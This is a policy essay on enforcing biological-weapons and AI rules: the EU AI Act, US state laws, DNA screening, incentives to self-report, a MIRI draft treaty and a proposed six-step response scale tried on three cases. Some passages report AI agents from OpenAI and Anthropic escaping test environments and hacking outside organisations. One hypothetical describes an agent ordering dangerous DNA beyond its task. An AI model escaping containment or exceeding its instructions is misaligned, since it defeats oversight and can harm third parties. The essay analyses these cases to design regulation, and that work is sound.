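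Governments meet their duty of prevention under Article IV in very different ways. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* notes that the BWC is vague about what national measures must cover, and that their breadth varies between parties. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974, before the convention entered into force, but the United States did not make private biological weapons work a crime until 1990. Governments state in their voluntary annual reports whether they have relevant laws, but not how often they enforce them.

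The UN Security Council tried to close such gaps in April 2004, soon after a private network that sold nuclear technology was exposed. Its Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, including states outside the BWC. Governments must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws that forbid such actors to make, acquire or use them. They must also track and secure related materials, and police their borders and exports.

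"Related materials" includes equipment and technology on national control lists. Several countries already list some DNA synthesisers. If a government added a dangerous biological AI model to its list, the resolution would arguably require that government to control the model, but nothing obliges governments to add one.

A committee of all fifteen Council members tracks progress. Its experts fill in a table of several hundred entries for each country, using the country's own reports and published laws. The committee also puts countries that want help in touch with those that offer it. By 2022 more than 180 of the UN's 193 members had submitted at least one report. But the entries mostly record whether a law exists, so a country's table can look complete even if nobody enforces the laws listed in it.

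A state that does nothing faces no set penalty under the resolution. The committee is not a sanctions committee and cannot investigate or prosecute. The Council reserved the right to take further decisions, but it has apparently never penalised a government merely for lacking these laws. A new treaty could usefully add a mild penalty for governments that ignore offers of help for years. It could also require each state to report how many suppliers and developers it inspected, how many failed, and what happened to those that did.

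### When a company's act becomes its government's violation

A state is most clearly responsible for a company's violation when its officials order the company to break the rule. International courts apply a strict test for this. The United States had paid, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that it was not responsible for their abuses, because it had not controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that reasoning, a government grant alone would not make a state responsible for a private biotechnology company's violations. A state would be responsible for violations by a military institute, however, because the institute is part of the state, and a state is responsible for its own officials even when they exceed their orders.

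A government can also become responsible for a private act after it happens. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 without clear instructions from the state. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that the occupation became Iran's own act once its leaders endorsed it and decided to keep the hostages.

With DNA suppliers and AI developers, a state is more likely to be at fault through tolerance or carelessness. Courts judge such failures by due diligence, the care that a reasonable government would take to prevent harm. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, the International Court of Justice said that due diligence requires vigilance in enforcing rules as well as adopting them. In a 2011 advisory opinion on companies that mine the ocean floor, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that riskier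 activities demand more care, and that a state that took all necessary measures is not liable for a company's breach.

Due diligence is therefore a duty of effort, not results, which is fair but leaves room for dispute over how much effort is enough. A regulator that ignores two years of complaints about a supplier has clearly failed. It is harder to judge one that inspects each supplier once in five years because it has only three inspectors. A treaty could settle this by setting minimum standards, such as one unannounced inspection and ten test orders per supplier each year, and action within 30 days of a failure. A state that didn't meet them would be in violation even if no supplier had shipped a dangerous order.

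### The European Union's powers over AI developers

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a working response scale for AI companies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but for models on the market before August 2025 they begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

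| Measure | Main condition | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | None; the talks are informal | Regular since 2025 |
| Information request | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline | In use since late August |
| Evaluation of the model | A decision that specifies the access required | None announced |
| Request to comply or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation that raised serious concern | None announced |
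| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | None announced |
| Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence, and a chance to reply | None |

The European Commission calls the informal dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases they do not resolve. Under *Article 91*, the Commission's information requests must warn the company that it can be fined for a false or incomplete answer. For evaluations, which are much more thorough, the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for source code and model weights, with as much access as the company's own staff have, and require the company to switch off logs that would record what they tested. The power over logs is sensible because a developer that knew the test questions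 could train its model to pass.

The measures on the company's conduct are formally requests, but the European Commission can fine a company that ignores one. Under *Article 93*, a developer can also offer commitments during the talks. These work much like a correction plan. The Commission can make them binding and close the matter, and it can reopen the case if the developer breaks them.

The Commission does not have to use the measures in order. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if the evidence at first sight shows an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Of the existing powers described here, this one is best suited to preventing irreversible harm. To use it in time, the Commission depends on companies to notify it when they are developing one of the most advanced models.

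Fines come later, after the company has had at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years to act. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the EU's highest court can cancel, lower or raise it. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, it is €15 million, which could ruin a small developer.

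The Act would cover chatbots but probably not the specialised design tools that most concern biologists. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, images or video. Evo 2 easily passed the computing threshold, but it produces DNA sequences. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, sees today's risks mainly in cybersecurity but warned that powerful models could later help to develop biological weapons.

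### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission sent its first information requests under the EU AI Act in late August 2026, less than a month after its investigatory powers took effect. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about safety, security and outside testing, and sent a separate set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

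OpenAI and Anthropic are the harder case. During the summer, both disclosed that their AI agents, models that take actions on a computer instead of only answering questions, had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays, without having verified it, a Euronews report that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

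In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to unnamed sources. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had used only the mildest of its formal powers. This is reasonable for a new regulator with a complicated case, but a developer could train and publish a model in the time between the incidents and the first formal proceedings.

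Both companies may also have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research before a model goes on the market. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It is unclear whether courts would accept that reading. A biological treaty should make clear whether it covers unreleased models, because an institute could use a dangerous model for years without ever selling it, and thieves could steal it before release.

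Staffing also limits the EU AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. Politics may be a greater limit, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and the first two companies in line for enforcement are American.

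### American state laws and the White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026.

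Amodei supported all three laws but describes them as transparency laws, and he now wants the federal government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. California's law makes developers publish a safety plan and follow it, but does not let the state stop a release. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual sales for a company with revenue of $20 billion, so the penalty alone would hardly deter it. The law's computing threshold, 10^26 operations, is fifty times what Evo 2 used.

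Federal measures are voluntary. Under an executive order from June 2026, the government vets the most advanced models for up to a month before release if their developers agree, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits.

In December officials and companies agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Companies that miss these deadlines face no formal penalty.

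The accord may still have some legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed. If someone later sued a developer for negligence, its failure to hire an auditor could count against it. This penalty would be slow and uncertain, and would come only after the harm.

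### Dangerous pathogens and custom DNA

Governments regulate pathogens much more strictly. After the Harris case Congress ordered rules on transferring dangerous agents, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 it extended them to possession. Laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed "select agents" must register with one of two federal agencies, let the FBI check their staff, and admit inspectors. The agencies can demand corrections, suspend or revoke a registration, and impose fines. The statute originally capped fines at $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, and the caps have since risen for inflation. Knowingly holding a listed agent without registration is punishable by up to five years in prison, and developing a biological weapon by up to life.

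Suspending a laboratory's research can harm it more than a fine. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory, and the university did not report it as the law required. An activist group uncovered the case the next year by requesting records. The government then stopped all the university's work with listed agents for months, and in 2008 the university paid $1 million.

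The American rules depend on the list, however, so a laboratory that holds nothing on it and takes no federal money gets little federal oversight. In December 2022 a local code inspector in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed laboratory with containers labelled as pathogens. The federal charges against its operator concerned Covid tests rather than the containers.

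Screening of DNA orders has far weaker legal support than control of the pathogens themselves. American policy has worked mainly through buyers. A 2024 framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed. Under his order, researchers who break the rules could also lose their funding and be barred from federal life science grants for up to five years. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would regulate suppliers directly.

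| Place | Screening rule | What a supplier that skips the checks risks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A condition of federal research funding | Mainly the loss of federally funded customers |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance published in October 2024, which is voluntary | Mainly its reputation |
| European Union | None across the whole union yet; the Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 | Little at present; penalties if the Act passes |

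In all three places, a supplier could still face prosecution if it exported controlled material without a licence or knowingly helped to make a weapon. The proposed Biotech Act would also require firms that sell certain "biotechnology products of concern", including some synthetic DNA, to check their customers and report suspicious orders. It will become law only if the European Parliament and the member governments agree on a text.

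Voluntary screening has limits. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders with 38 suppliers for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 sent them. The pieces were legal to sell and harmless on their own. Many of those firms did screen their orders, so a legal duty to screen would not have been enough either. A regulator would need to run such tests itself.

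Frequent tests also allow modest penalties. Suppose a supplier saves €50,000 a year by not screening. If test orders have a 50% chance of exposing it, any penalty above €100,000 is enough to deter it. If the regulator runs no tests and the chance of exposure is 1%, the penalty must exceed €5 million, which a small firm cannot pay. Its owners would lose only the company, so raising the fine beyond what the firm can pay would not deter them further.

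### Moving abroad and publishing models

A company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Shipowners have done this for a century by registering their vessels in countries with light regulation, and the law of the sea chamber warned in 2011 against "sponsoring States of convenience" for seabed mining. European authorities have partly remedied the problem in shipping by inspecting foreign ships when they dock, detaining unsafe ones and banning repeat offenders, wherever they are registered.

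The AI Act works in the same way, because it applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A company can escape the Act by moving only if it also gives up its European customers. A DNA supplier with most of its sales in Europe and America would probably rather screen than lose them, but one with customers only in lax countries would not have that incentive. Customs officers cannot help much either, since they cannot tell one tube of DNA from another. The American approach has an advantage here, because a rule on what researchers may buy still applies when they order from abroad. Criminal law can also apply to people abroad. For example, the American ban on biological weapons covers American citizens anywhere in the world.

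Openly released models are harder to reach, because a recall by the Commission would not bind people who already have copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used for the original training. Removing safeguards can take far less, so someone who downloads a model and removes them usually does not count as its provider. National criminal law would still apply if that person made a weapon, but in practice regulators have to test open models before publication.

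### When an AI agent exceeds its instructions

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have told the agents to attack outside organisations. KultureGeek reports that in Anthropic's case, a testing partner misconfigured the environment, which gave the model real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. At least two companies therefore had some part in what happened.

The AI Act is fairly well suited to violations involving AI agents because its test is whether the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so the model's objective makes no difference. Criminal law is less suitable because weapons offences usually require a person who knew what was happening. Suppose a vaccine company tells an AI agent to finish a project, and the agent orders dangerous DNA that the project does not need. There may be no human who has committed a weapons crime, although the company was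 careless to let software place such orders without supervision.

Screening rules could close most of this gap by requiring a named person to approve, and answer for, each order for a sequence of concern. The developer would remain responsible for testing the agent. Responsibility is probably simpler to establish for states, because a government that is responsible for officials who exceed their orders can hardly escape responsibility by blaming its own software. If the agent belongs to a private company, the state's responsibility again depends on whether it exercised due diligence, and a first accident would normally count as neglect. If officials then helped to hide the accident, it would count as deliberate evasion.

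### How heavy fines affect self-reporting

Regulators learn about many accidents only from the people who caused them. A company, like a state, has reason to confess only if that costs it less than the penalty it can expect for staying silent. If q is the chance that others discover the violation and r is the share of the fine that the regulator takes off for reporting it, this means that

r > 1 − q

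If the chance of discovery is 30%, the reduction for reporting must exceed 70%, whether the fine is €1 million or €600 million. But heavier fines make better concealment worthwhile. Suppose a company can spend €5 million to lower the chance of discovery from 30% to 10%. If the fine is €10 million, this reduces the expected penalty by €2 million, which is less than the concealment costs. If the fine is €600 million, it reduces the expected penalty by €120 million, and the reduction for reporting would then have to exceed 90%.

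A smaller reduction would be enough if violations were more likely to be discovered. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure tool through which people who work with AI developers can report possible violations. If such tips raised the chance of discovery to 60%, a reduction of just over 40% would be enough.

Regulators in other fields have tried large reductions in penalties for violators who report themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive all of the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and repairs it. The agency can still collect whatever the company gained from the violation, and it excludes repeat offenders and cases of serious harm. The EU gives full immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses,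 which saved the truck maker MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion in 2016. But that method depends on guilty firms racing one another to confess, and a laboratory that hides an accident alone has no rival that could confess first.

Aviation may be the better model, and Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble it. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a NASA system within ten days usually avoid a penalty, unless the mistake involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes their names before it shares lessons from the reports.

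In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. The FBI investigated him. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him on 47 other counts, mostly over research contracts and a few over a shipment to Tanzania. He received two years in prison. Some of those charges may have been justified, but scientists who watched the case could easily conclude that it was safer to say nothing.

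Neither the AI Act nor California's law sets a fixed reduction in penalties for disclosure. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments when setting a fine, but Article 101 does not mention self-reporting. A biological regime should state the reduction in advance. A developer or supplier that reported an accident within three days, stopped the activity and handed over its records could lose only what it had gained, while one that concealed the accident would pay the full fine and face suspension. Nobody should get the reduction for deliberate weapons work. Failing to monitor for accidents should be a separate offence, since a company could otherwise avoid reporting them by not looking.

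The Commission's case against OpenAI and Anthropic could set an early precedent, because both companies disclosed the incidents. If it fined them as heavily as companies that had kept quiet, other developers would have a reason to keep quiet about their own incidents. If it imposed no penalty, developers might decide that a public statement was enough. A moderate fine for any poor risk assessment, with the reduction for disclosure stated as a separate figure, would avoid both problems.

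## A complete response scale, tried on three cases

A regulator can fine a developer on its own, but governments that want to respond to each other's violations need triggers, voting rules and deadlines agreed in advance. Several groups have drafted international agreements on AI, but they have thought hard about how to detect violations and much less about how to respond to them.

### Enforcement in proposed AI agreements

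The fullest text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The paper contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary. The five-day deadline for clarifications described earlier comes from Article XI. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22.

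Article III puts the United States and China in charge, at least at first, as the only members of an Executive Council. Both must agree for the Council to approve an action, and either can veto a decision by the treaty's technical staff. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement with few decision-makers can adapt faster. That is probably true while the two governments agree. But the draft has no recusal rule, so either government could block the Council's response to its own suspected violation.

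Article IX deals with people and organisations. Each government must create or empower an agency that penalises forbidden research, in proportion to the violation and heavily enough to deter others. The draft sets no amounts. Scher and colleagues expect the penalties may have to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that governments could extend the idea of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence.

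Under Article X, a government must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call, up to 20 times a year. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the CWC's challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, but an inspection under their draft needs the consent of both the United States and China.

Under Article XI, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and then meet the five-day deadline. If its answer doesn't settle the matter, the complaining government can ask the Council to judge. When the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or new restrictions, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

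Under Article XII, those include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes, which any party may take against members and non-members alike. The acting government needs "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. Its action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Outside emergencies, the government should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action.

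The proposed treaty is unusually explicit about the use of force. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat deters better than an implied one, and that writing it down lets the parties limit its misuse. But a treaty probably cannot make an attack lawful in advance, because the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties, and a country that never joined has not agreed to its terms. The review of strikes is also weak, since the United States or China could veto a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

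The draft does not grade its responses, so the Council chooses from the same list of measures whether a government answered a question late or hid a data centre. The standard of proof does not rise much with the severity of the response either, as a challenge inspection requires "credible information" and a military strike requires "credible evidence". The draft sets strict deadlines for the accused state but none for the Council's decision. It states clearly when Protective Actions must end, which is better than many treaties, but sets no ending conditions for sanctions or the surrender of hardware.

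Scher and colleagues have a clever answer to the problem of intent. Under Article II, anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence, which avoids months of argument about purpose. This presumption is fairly reasonable for AI because few people have an innocent reason to hide an enormous training run, but a similar one in biology would wrongly condemn vaccine makers.

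The draft covers biology only by accident. A new model as large as Evo 2 would use about twice the permitted computation, though the technical staff could exempt it as medical technology. Article VIII encourages drug discovery and other specialised research, so the draft might not restrict a smaller biological model at all. Article XII authorises action only against superintelligence. The closest the draft comes to a rule on biological weapons is in a list of first steps, which suggests that the United States and China agree on standards for testing and openly releasing models that could help to make them. These gaps are not flaws, since the treaty has another purpose, but simply adding biology to the draft would not work because its checks depend on finding chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites may miss data centres with fewer than about 10,000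 advanced chips, and Evo 2 needed only about 2,000.

Other proposals describe penalties in less detail. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare enforcement to income tax, which employers withhold from wages before the tax office collects whatever is still owed. In their scheme, licences and customer checks work like withholding, while fines and the seizure of illicit chips work like the later collection. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not rank these penalties or explain how to apply them to a government. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation matters most if countries with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with countries without it, which is uncertain.

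Specialists in verification usually don't study penalties. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish an agreement's rules, the institutions that penalise violations and the technical tools for checking compliance, but study only the tools. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also leave out enforcement. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, leave proportionate responses to future research, but note that small-scale chip smuggling deserves a weaker response than an illegal training run.

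*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a response scale. When evidence is ambiguous, it proposes first requesting clarification, then investigating the suspicious site more thoroughly than inspectors could afford to investigate every site. Because such an investigation is expensive, the inspected side has a reason to keep its records in order. What should follow the investigation is still an open question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists "What does the escalation ladder look like?" among about 400 research questions.

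### Six steps

The scale in the table is illustrative. It assumes a treaty with 120 parties, the four model obligations, a permanent staff and an independent panel of nine experts. The parties vote by secure message so that they don't have to wait for an annual meeting, and the accused state does not vote. The grades are technical lapse (1), serious neglect (2), deliberate evasion (3) and support for a weapon (4).

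| Step | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who decides | Time limit | Content | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clarification | A missed deadline, a flag that an analyst has checked, or another party's question | A specific reason to ask | Staff, without a vote | 5 days for the release of an AI model, 30 days for anything else | Written questions and an offer of help | Staff have checked the answer |
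| 2. Correction plan | A violation of grade 1 or 2 | The state admits it, or records show it | Staff and the state; the panel if they disagree for 30 days | Dangerous activity stops at once; repairs take up to 12 months, with one extension of 90 days | Dated targets, training and money | The state meets the last target and passes a test |
| 3. Public finding and special inspection | A refused plan, a missed final date, or signs of grade 3 or 4 | Reasonable suspicion to inspect; more likely than not for a finding | An inspection goes ahead unless two-thirds of votes cast stop it; a panel majority makes the finding | 48 hours to stop an inspection, then 24 hours for access; 60 days for a finding | Visits, interviews, samples and published reasons | The panel clears the state, or the state corrects the violation |
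| 4. Suspension of membership benefits | A finding of grade 3 or 4 | More likely than not | The state loses its vote automatically for 90 days; anything more needs two-thirds of votes cast | The parties vote within 30 days and review the result every year | Loss of votes, offices, research grants and shared testing facilities; help with compliance continues | Inspectors confirm each correction, and benefits return in stages |
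| 5. Coordinated sanctions | A grade 4 finding, or grade 3 evasion that continues 90 days after suspension | Clear and convincing | Two-thirds of votes cast to recommend them; each government decides under its own law | First round within 30 days, second round three months later, review every year | Measures against the institute or company and its directors, then loans and advanced technology | Inspectors confirm that the activity has stopped and can return to check |
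| 6. Referral for measures under the UN Charter | A grade 4 finding; can run alongside step 5 | Clear and convincing to refer; fully conclusive for force | Two-thirds of votes cast to refer; the Security Council then needs nine votes and no veto | The parties vote within 14 days; the Council sets its own pace | Compulsory inspections, sanctions or, as a last resort, force | The date in the resolution arrives and the Council has not renewed it |

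A case starts at the step the evidence justifies, so a state suspected of making a weapon never gets a year to write a correction plan. If a state knowingly refuses to correct a grade 2 violation after a public finding, the violation becomes deliberate and moves to grade 3.

No government has to vote in favour of anything before step 4. The treaty's staff can ask questions, an inspection goes ahead by default, and the panel makes the finding. Even if each stage takes the longest time allowed, a suspected evader can lose its benefits about four months after the first question, whereas Syria kept its vote for four years after the attacks.

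The end date in step 6 matters because the Security Council needs a new vote to lift a measure that has no end date, and any permanent member could veto that vote. With an end date, any permanent member can instead veto renewal and let the measure lapse. For sanctions that hurt a whole population, ending too early is a safer mistake than lasting too long. It is less safe for inspections, which the Council could authorise for longer.

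### A screening law two years late

The treaty requires every party to have a DNA screening law by 1 January 2030. A small state with three DNA suppliers lists a law on time, and its entry looks complete. In January 2032 a member of the treaty's staff reads the law and finds that it covers exports of pathogens but not custom DNA. The state is now two years late, and its government may not be aware of this.

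The staff ask for an explanation on 12 January. The health ministry answers on 9 February that it misread the rule and has only two lawyers for all its treaty work. Nobody has hidden anything, but still having no law this long after the deadline is serious neglect.

On 10 March the staff and the ministry publish a correction plan. The suppliers must immediately hold every order that contains a sequence of concern until a regulator in a neighbouring country has checked it. A treaty fund pays for another lawyer and for training four inspectors. The law must take effect by 1 January 2033, and the suppliers must pass test orders by 10 March 2033.

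The government delivers a good draft but then loses an election, and parliament misses the January date. Since the state has completed the earlier steps, the panel grants the extension to 8 June. The law takes effect on 2 May. The staff place ten test orders with each supplier, and the suppliers handle 28 of the 30 correctly. They pass a repeat of the two failed tests on 30 May. The staff close the case on 6 June, almost seventeen months after the first question, without a vote by any government at any stage.

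The scale works here because help comes before punishment and the risky orders stop on the first day. If the treaty had given everybody five days to answer, as the MIRI draft does, a slow ministry would have looked evasive. There would have been nobody to write the law if the first penalty had been to withdraw assistance.

The plan could still fail if donors don't pay into the fund, because its deadlines would remain but there would be no money for the lawyer. The staff also found the problem two years late because they had trusted a list of laws. If they had placed test orders themselves in 2030, the suppliers' failures would have exposed the gap in the first year, which would have mattered more than any change to the penalties.

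### A published model and a passive government

On 3 May 2032 a company publishes the weights of a biological AI model without first getting the independent tests that the treaty requires. Its government has a law that requires the tests but has never enforced it.

The staff ask about the release on 4 May, and the ministry replies on 9 May that it is a private matter. By then people have downloaded, say, 5,000 copies. The company has broken national law, but the government is not yet in violation, because the treaty gives its regulator 30 days to act after a failure. The regulator does nothing. On 3 June the staff propose a plan for the government to order the company to withdraw the file and submit its next model for testing, but the government refuses.

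The file is public, so the panel does not need to visit anyone. It asks two laboratories to test the published version, and both find that the safeguards fail. On 20 July the panel publishes a finding of serious neglect, adopted by eight votes to one. On 1 August the ministry writes that it still has no plans to act, and the panel raises the violation to deliberate evasion. The state automatically loses its vote. On 25 August the other parties vote 74 to 30 (71% of the votes cast), with 15 abstentions, to suspend the state's research grants and its use of shared testing facilities.

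The suspension hurts the country's scientists more than the company. Pressure on the company begins on 23 November, when the 90 days end and the parties recommend sanctions by 76 votes to 29, with 14 abstentions. Several governments bar the company from public contracts and tell cloud providers in their countries not to host its untested models. The company submits its next model for testing before Christmas, and its government starts enforcing the law in February.

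The scale can therefore affect the next release but not the first. Most of the copying happened in the first week, so shorter deadlines would not have helped much, but an earlier trigger would have. If the treaty had required developers to file their test results 60 days before publication, in this case by 4 March, the staff could have asked on 5 March and had an answer by 10 March, while the weights were still on the company's computers. The panel could have published a finding in April, and governments that host file-sharing sites could have told those sites to refuse the model.

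This depends on somebody knowing that the model exists. The MIRI draft addresses that problem by requiring approval before some training runs begin. If the company had used 5 × 10^23 operations, it would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A model trained with fewer than 10^22 operations would need no approval, however dangerous its subject. A biological treaty could require notice of all training runs that use data on dangerous pathogens, whatever their size, but a developer that wanted to hide a model could withhold the notice as easily as the test results.

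### A military laboratory that stays closed

The last case involves a permanent member of the Security Council. In early 2033, an AI company reports that accounts linked to one of its military institutes have asked for suspicious designs. Another country finds that the institute has bought far more equipment than its published work needs. The two reports come from independent sources, so they meet the standard of reasonable suspicion.

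The staff write to the government on 7 February. On 9 March it answers that the institute makes vaccines for soldiers and that everything else is secret. The next day, another party requests a special inspection. In the 48 hours allowed, 38 governments vote to stop the inspection, 61 vote to let it proceed and 20 do not vote. The inspectors arrive on 13 March, and guards turn them away.

The voting rule has already affected the outcome, because stopping the inspection would have taken 66 of the 99 votes. If the treaty had instead required a two-thirds majority in favour, the 61 votes would have fallen short and the state would have had no inspection to refuse. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could have vetoed the inspection.

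On 25 March the panel finds unanimously that the state blocked an inspection, which is deliberate evasion. It also finds, by seven votes to two, that the evidence does not show whether the institute is making a weapon. On 20 April the parties vote 71 to 34, with 14 abstentions, to suspend the state from its offices and from using shared facilities. The majority is just over two-thirds of the votes for or against. The suspension has little effect on the state, which has its own facilities.

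In July a recommendation to impose sanctions fails, with 62 votes in favour, 41 against and 16 abstentions. Some governments can still act under their own laws, and 28 of them freeze the institute's assets and stop selling it equipment. They have clear and convincing evidence only of the refusal, so they can penalise that but not a weapons programme. The state cuts off exports of a mineral that their factories need, and by December nine of the 28 have dropped these measures.

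Suppose a scientist then leaves the institute with documents that describe a weapon, and the panel finds by seven votes to two that the state supported such a weapon. The parties refer the case to the Security Council by 80 votes to 27, with 12 abstentions. Eleven members of the Council vote for compulsory inspections, three abstain and the accused state votes against. The resolution fails because the accused state is a permanent member with a veto, which would have blocked it even if the other fourteen members had voted in favour.

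Under a 2022 rule, the UN General Assembly meets within ten working days of a Security Council veto to debate it. The Assembly can recommend sanctions but cannot order them. No rule inside the biological treaty can change this. Barring an accused state from voting in the Security Council would require an amendment to the UN Charter, which any permanent member can block.

Managed access, which the CWC already uses, might have produced more information than a full search. It lets the host cover sensitive equipment, turn off computers and limit which rooms inspectors enter, as long as it finds another way to answer their questions. A state with ordinary military secrets therefore has less reason to refuse it. Suppose the probability that the institute is guilty starts at 10%. If 70% of innocent institutes and 95% of guilty ones would refuse a full search, a refusal raises that probability only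 to 13%. If 20% of innocent institutes and 90% of guilty ones would refuse managed access, a refusal raises it to 33%. That is far from proof, but it is enough to make more governments stop selling equipment to the institute.

Other countries can also make a secret weapon less useful to its owner by stocking vaccines and treatments for the agents in question and watching for unusual outbreaks. They can do this without a vote, and it does no harm if the institute turns out to be innocent. It may be the most useful thing they can do against a permanent member.

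### When there is no time for the next step

The ordinary sequence is sometimes too slow, such as when a supplier is about to ship a dangerous order or a developer has announced that it will publish an untested model on Friday. Governments can then use provisional measures, which are temporary orders that prevent harm during an investigation.

Provisional measures are justified when serious harm is likely before the next ordinary step could take effect. They should stop the danger rather than punish anyone, and the person who orders them should be able to reverse them. A treaty body could ask governments to hold a shipment, delay a release, seal a freezer or block an institute's remote access to an AI model. Destroying a laboratory would not qualify because nobody can reverse it.

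Reversible measures need much less proof than sanctions. Suppose a two-week delay does 1 unit of harm to an innocent developer and prevents 49 units of harm by a guilty one. By the earlier formula for standards of proof, a 2% suspicion is enough. But if officials always acted on 2% suspicions, 49 of every 50 delays would fall on innocent developers. Companies would also learn to report their rivals, because a two-week delay is a serious setback in the AI business. Emergency powers that require so little proof therefore need quick review and a firm time limit.

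The MIRI draft contains two models of emergency power. The head of its technical staff can change training limits or the boundaries of forbidden research at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The staff can also pause a training run that shows worrying abilities, with no time limit, until they decide it is safe to continue. The thirty-day rule is better because officials who ordered a pause may be reluctant to admit that they were wrong. However, it allows either Council member to let a justified measure lapse by refusing to approve it.

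A biological treaty could copy the time limit without the veto. Three members of the panel would be on call, and any two of them could order a measure for up to 14 days. The full panel would hear the state and the company within seven days, and could extend the measure to 30 days by majority vote. Extending it further, up to 90 days, would require two-thirds of the parties' votes. The panel could not order a second measure on the same evidence. Panel members from countries with a competing developer should stand aside.

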